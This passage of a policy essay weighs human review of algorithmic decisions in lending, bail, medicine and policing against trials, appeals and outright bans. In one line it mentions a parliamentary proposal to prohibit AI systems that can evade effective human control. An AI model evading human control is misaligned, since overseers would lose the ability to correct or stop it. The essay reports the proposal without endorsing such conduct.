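Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants human review to have stronger legal backing. Crick reports that the committee asks for informed and independent reviewers and recommends a risk-based AI Bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent statutory body to oversee AI.

The European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics advisers took a similar position in a November 2026 joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that traditional guard rails no longer suffice, but they want the EU to enforce the AI Act and avoid compromising existing laws. They would let lower-risk uses of AI progress faster and require stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

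It makes sense to also consider whether a decision can be reversed. The case for human review beforehand is much stronger for surgery than for loans, because nobody can undo an unnecessary operation, while a bank that wrongly refuses a loan can sometimes grant it a week later.

The best argument for this position is that few organisations have seriously tried human review. The failures in Poland's employment offices, Robodebt and Cigna happened where reviewers had no time or no freedom to disagree, so we can learn little from them about reviewers who have both. In the Beijing knee study and the Swedish breast-screening trial, people working with AI did well.

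But better conditions don't always help. The professionals in the European Commission's discrimination experiment had no manager pressuring them and still adopted the AI's bias.

DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary by a small American non-profit on the joint statement, gives a good hypothetical example of the same problem. A housing clerk has 40 minutes to check a ranked list of 200 applicants, with one line of reasons beside each name. She can move anyone up or down. Twelve seconds per person is too little, but even a week would not solve her problem, because she can't see what the ranking left out and the applicants have no way to tell her. DG Humana asks whose agency the advisers want to protect, since the clerk could gain a lot while the applicants gain none.

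### Make institutions prove that review works

Ben Green of the University of Michigan, an influential critic of human oversight rules, reviewed 41 policies and found that they require more of people than they can reliably do. Green (2021) adds that the policies therefore make faulty or controversial government algorithms look acceptable, which is the more troubling flaw. If Green is right, a review requirement that doesn't work is worse than no requirement, because a government may adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected, and both the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

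Green proposes moving the burden from the reviewer to the institution in two stages. First, the agency must justify using an algorithm for a given decision at all, and support any planned human oversight with empirical evidence. Then the public must have a chance to review that justification, and the agency can't adopt the algorithm without democratic approval.

Poland's labour ministry would first have had to explain why a score should determine how much help an unemployed person gets, and then run a trial in which advisers with realistic caseloads corrected a reasonable share of the algorithm's mistakes. If managers had prohibited overrides, the trial would have failed, and the ministry would have discovered the problem before any job seeker was harmed.

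The bank could run such a trial with old loans, since it knows which of those borrowers repaid. It would compare the system alone, the officers alone and the officers with the system. The EU AI Act doesn't require the trial. The bank must describe its human oversight in the fundamental rights impact assessment, but that is much easier than showing that the oversight works.

The weakness of this approach is that the institution produces the evidence. An agency that has already paid for a system has a strong incentive to design an easy trial, and public consultation is also a formality if nobody reads it. The trial's results can go out of date as soon as the vendor updates the model. Green's second stage also depends on democratic control, which private banks don't have, so a regulator would have to stand in for the public, much as the committee's proposal for prior approval implies.

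Legal scholar Johann Laux, who with Kevin Baum compared oversight under the GDPR and the AI Act, partly answers this in a 2024 article on "institutionalised distrust". He borrows from democratic theory the idea that citizens can trust a government partly because its institutions are designed on the assumption that officials may be incompetent or self-interested. Officials therefore have to give reasons and serve limited terms, and courts can overrule them. Laux wants human oversight to be designed on the same assumption. Crick says this shifts attention from the reviewer to the competence, information and incentives around her.

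At the bank, that could mean rotating reviewers, requiring more than one person to settle disputed cases and letting outsiders inspect the results. These rules would make self-serving trials harder to get away with, but they would not determine whether the bank should remove the officers or the system if an honest trial showed that the officers made the system's decisions worse.

### Remove the reviewer where the machine does better

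The American legal scholar Aziz Huq would often leave the decision to a machine. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he argues that people would be better off with a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that meets standards of accuracy, fairness and privacy.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues provided some of the best-known evidence for this view in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They studied bail in New York City, where judges decide which defendants to release before trial. In their simulation, an algorithm that ranked defendants by risk could have cut crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to about 42% without more crime. "Crime" in the New York data mostly meant failing to appear in court. If those figures are roughly right, judges' discretion keeps thousands of people in jail unnecessarily.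 But the simulation could not capture everything judges care about, and nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. To address the second problem, the researchers compared strict and lenient judges who had received similar cases.

In 2018 America's Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. It gives a result in an ordinary doctor's surgery without a specialist reviewing the images first. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it on several hundred patients and found that it detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that developed the system, has argued that the makers of such systems should be liable for their mistakes.

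Requiring a doctor to approve each result would defeat the system's purpose, which is to test people who would otherwise see no eye specialist. Several safeguards replace the reviewer. The system does one narrow task, and researchers could check its answers against expert readings of the same eyes. Patients who test positive go on to a specialist, so a person soon reviews any false alarm. Those who test negative are supposed to return in a year, when the system may detect disease it missed.

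Lending has almost none of this. No specialist sees refused applicants afterwards. To learn whether they would have repaid, the bank would have to grant a small random sample of the loans its system recommends refusing and record which are repaid. The bank would lose some money to defaults, but without this test it can't justify claiming that its system is better than its officers at deciding whom to refuse.

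Removing review only from favourable decisions is much easier to defend. Cigna's software automatically pays most of the claims it processes, and few patients would want a doctor to delay the payment. A bank could let its system grant ordinary loans without review and have its officers review the refusals, provided it watches for borrowers who can't afford the loans they are offered.

### Forbid AI where nobody can check it

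Under Green's approach, an agency may not use an algorithm if it can't justify it or show that people can oversee it. The parliamentary committee goes further for the most powerful systems. According to Crick, it wants to prohibit those that risk widespread and very serious harm, including systems that can evade effective human control.

The argument for a ban is strongest where human review would make a bad use of AI look legitimate without improving it. Suppose a police force buys software that predicts from personality traits who will commit a crime. An officer can check that the software has the right name and address, but she cannot check a prediction about what a stranger will choose to do next year, so her signature would add no information.

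The EU AI Act bans predictions of this kind when they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover software that supports a person's assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if objective and verifiable facts already support that assessment. This exception is reasonable, since an investigator who has a fingerprint, for example, can check the prediction against it. But it also gives police forces a reason to present a prediction as support for a human assessment, even when the human review is only a token one. *AI Policy for Whom?*, a 2025 critique of AI regulation by Ericson, Carli and colleagues, complains that lawmakers rarely draw red lines around AI and often add exceptions when they do, for instance for national security.

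Banning an AI system also leaves its decisions to people, who may make them worse. The professionals in the Commission's experiment favoured applicants of their own nationality with or without AI, yet nobody proposes to stop them from hiring. Taken literally, "no AI without adequate human review" would outlaw the retinal test, which benefits patients. The rule makes more sense if it forbids systems that nobody can adequately check, whether through a reviewer, a trial against known answers or a prompt second examination. Crime prediction from personality would still be banned, and the housing list might be too, unless the office let applicants see and correct the information used to rank them.

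### Reject the human-centred premise

All these positions assume that people should control machines, but differ on how. Krištofík (2026) attacks this assumption in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. The article draws on critical posthumanism, whose proponents question the idea that humans are rational individuals separate from nature and technology. Critical posthumanism is not about enhancing people or giving rights to robots.

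The EU's expert group gave human beings "a unique and inalienable moral status" and treated technology as something outside them that they must control. Krištofík thinks this opposition no longer fits a society in which people and software constantly shape each other. Luciano Floridi, who sat on the expert group, has called the human-centric approach "anachronistic" and "trivially true".

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, presupposes a person capable of meaningful control, but Krištofík's argument implies that such a person may not exist. He would therefore reinterpret oversight as a continuing relationship among developers, users, affected people and the technology, rather than "a single chokepoint" at which somebody approves an output. Developers would have transparency duties, monitoring would be constant, and understanding of the system would be spread across everyone involved.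 In support, the paper cites research by Francesco Gualdi and Antonio Cordella, who found that accountability improved when courts made AI a full part of their workflow and stopped treating it as a tool outside legal reasoning.

The new approach is less radical than it sounds, because Krištofík keeps dignity, autonomy and fundamental rights and argues that it would protect them better. The critique of the single checkpoint is also right. A loan officer who acts at the end of a long chain of other people's choices should not bear all the responsibility, and much of the evidence on reviewers supports the critique.

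Sharing a duty across a network makes it hard to hold anyone to account, because a network can't pay a fine or appear in court, and each member can say that another should have acted. The useful parts of the proposal, such as transparency duties for developers, work because they apply to an identifiable party, and a legislature could adopt them without taking a position on posthumanism. The article also makes the current law sound stricter than it is by describing the oversight in Article 14 as "absolute", when the Act requires measures that are "appropriate and proportionate".

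Banks takes relationships seriously while avoiding this difficulty. She too thinks that oversight depends on connections between people, and she cites evidence that professionals using AI can't prevent bias by themselves. But her network consists of identifiable groups with jobs to do. For example, professionals can help developers collect and repair data and monitor the models.

Ericson and colleagues make a related criticism from economics. They argue that AI policy is designed for a rational, self-sufficient person who understands her rights and can enforce them, and that it treats anyone else as a vulnerable exception. Few banks will be persuaded by their remedy, an openly anti-capitalist AI policy. Their diagnosis is harder to dismiss, because a right of appeal does little for someone who doesn't know that a machine refused her, can't follow the explanation or has no time to write a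 letter.

### Where the positions really part

Better evidence would resolve some of the disagreement. If trials showed that well-supported loan officers caught most wrongful refusals and caused few new errors, hardly anyone would want to remove them. Three disputes would remain even then, or at least be much harder to settle.

One question is whether a human decision has value apart from its accuracy. If two banks wrongly refuse exactly the same applicants, one through software and the other through officers who read every file, someone who cares only about errors has no reason to prefer the second bank. Many people would prefer it anyway, because a person there considered their case. They might even accept a slightly higher risk of a wrong refusal in return, though no experiment can determine how much higher it should be. But this preference doesn't support the review that many organisations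 now provide, because approving a recommendation with a click shows the applicant no respect. If respect is the aim, ten real conversations with people about to lose something important are worth more than 400 of these approvals.

Another question is whether institutions can test themselves. Green and those who would drop review both rely on testing, so the question matters whether or not reviewers are kept. The record is discouraging. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis model before anyone had evaluated it independently, and Uber could not show a Dutch court that its reviewers did much. The EU's advisers are surely right that Europe needs the capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. Claims about reviewers should be evaluated independently too.

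The last dispute is whether an appeal afterwards can replace a review beforehand. Appeals let officers concentrate their limited time on the refusals that people contest. If the bank refuses 100 people a day and officers review each case for ten minutes, the reviews take 1,000 minutes. If the bank reviewed nobody in advance and five of the 100 appealed, the same officers could spend more than three hours on each appeal, enough to call the applicant and her employer and check all the records.

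The other 95 would get nothing, however. Suppose ten of the 100 refusals are wrong and an officer who reviews them all catches half, so five people get their loans. If only 5% of the wrongly refused appeal, even a perfect appeal process rescues one person every two days. In general, appeals correct more wrongful refusals than prior review only if

a × s > c,

where a is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, s is the share of those appeals that succeed, and c is the share of wrongful refusals that a reviewer would have caught. With a success rate of 80%, more than 62% of the wrongly refused would have to appeal to beat an officer who catches half. In the UnitedHealth case, the families say that about 0.2% of patients did.

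The comparison changes if the review is only a formality. If a bank's officer catches only 1% of wrongful refusals, the bank would probably treat applicants better by replacing her with a clear notice, a phone number and someone with three hours to listen. Telling applicants which facts counted against them could lead more of them to appeal. But even a generous appeal comes too late for some decisions, such as an arrest or the suspension of a driver who needs this week's income, so the case for human review before those decisions take effect remains strong.
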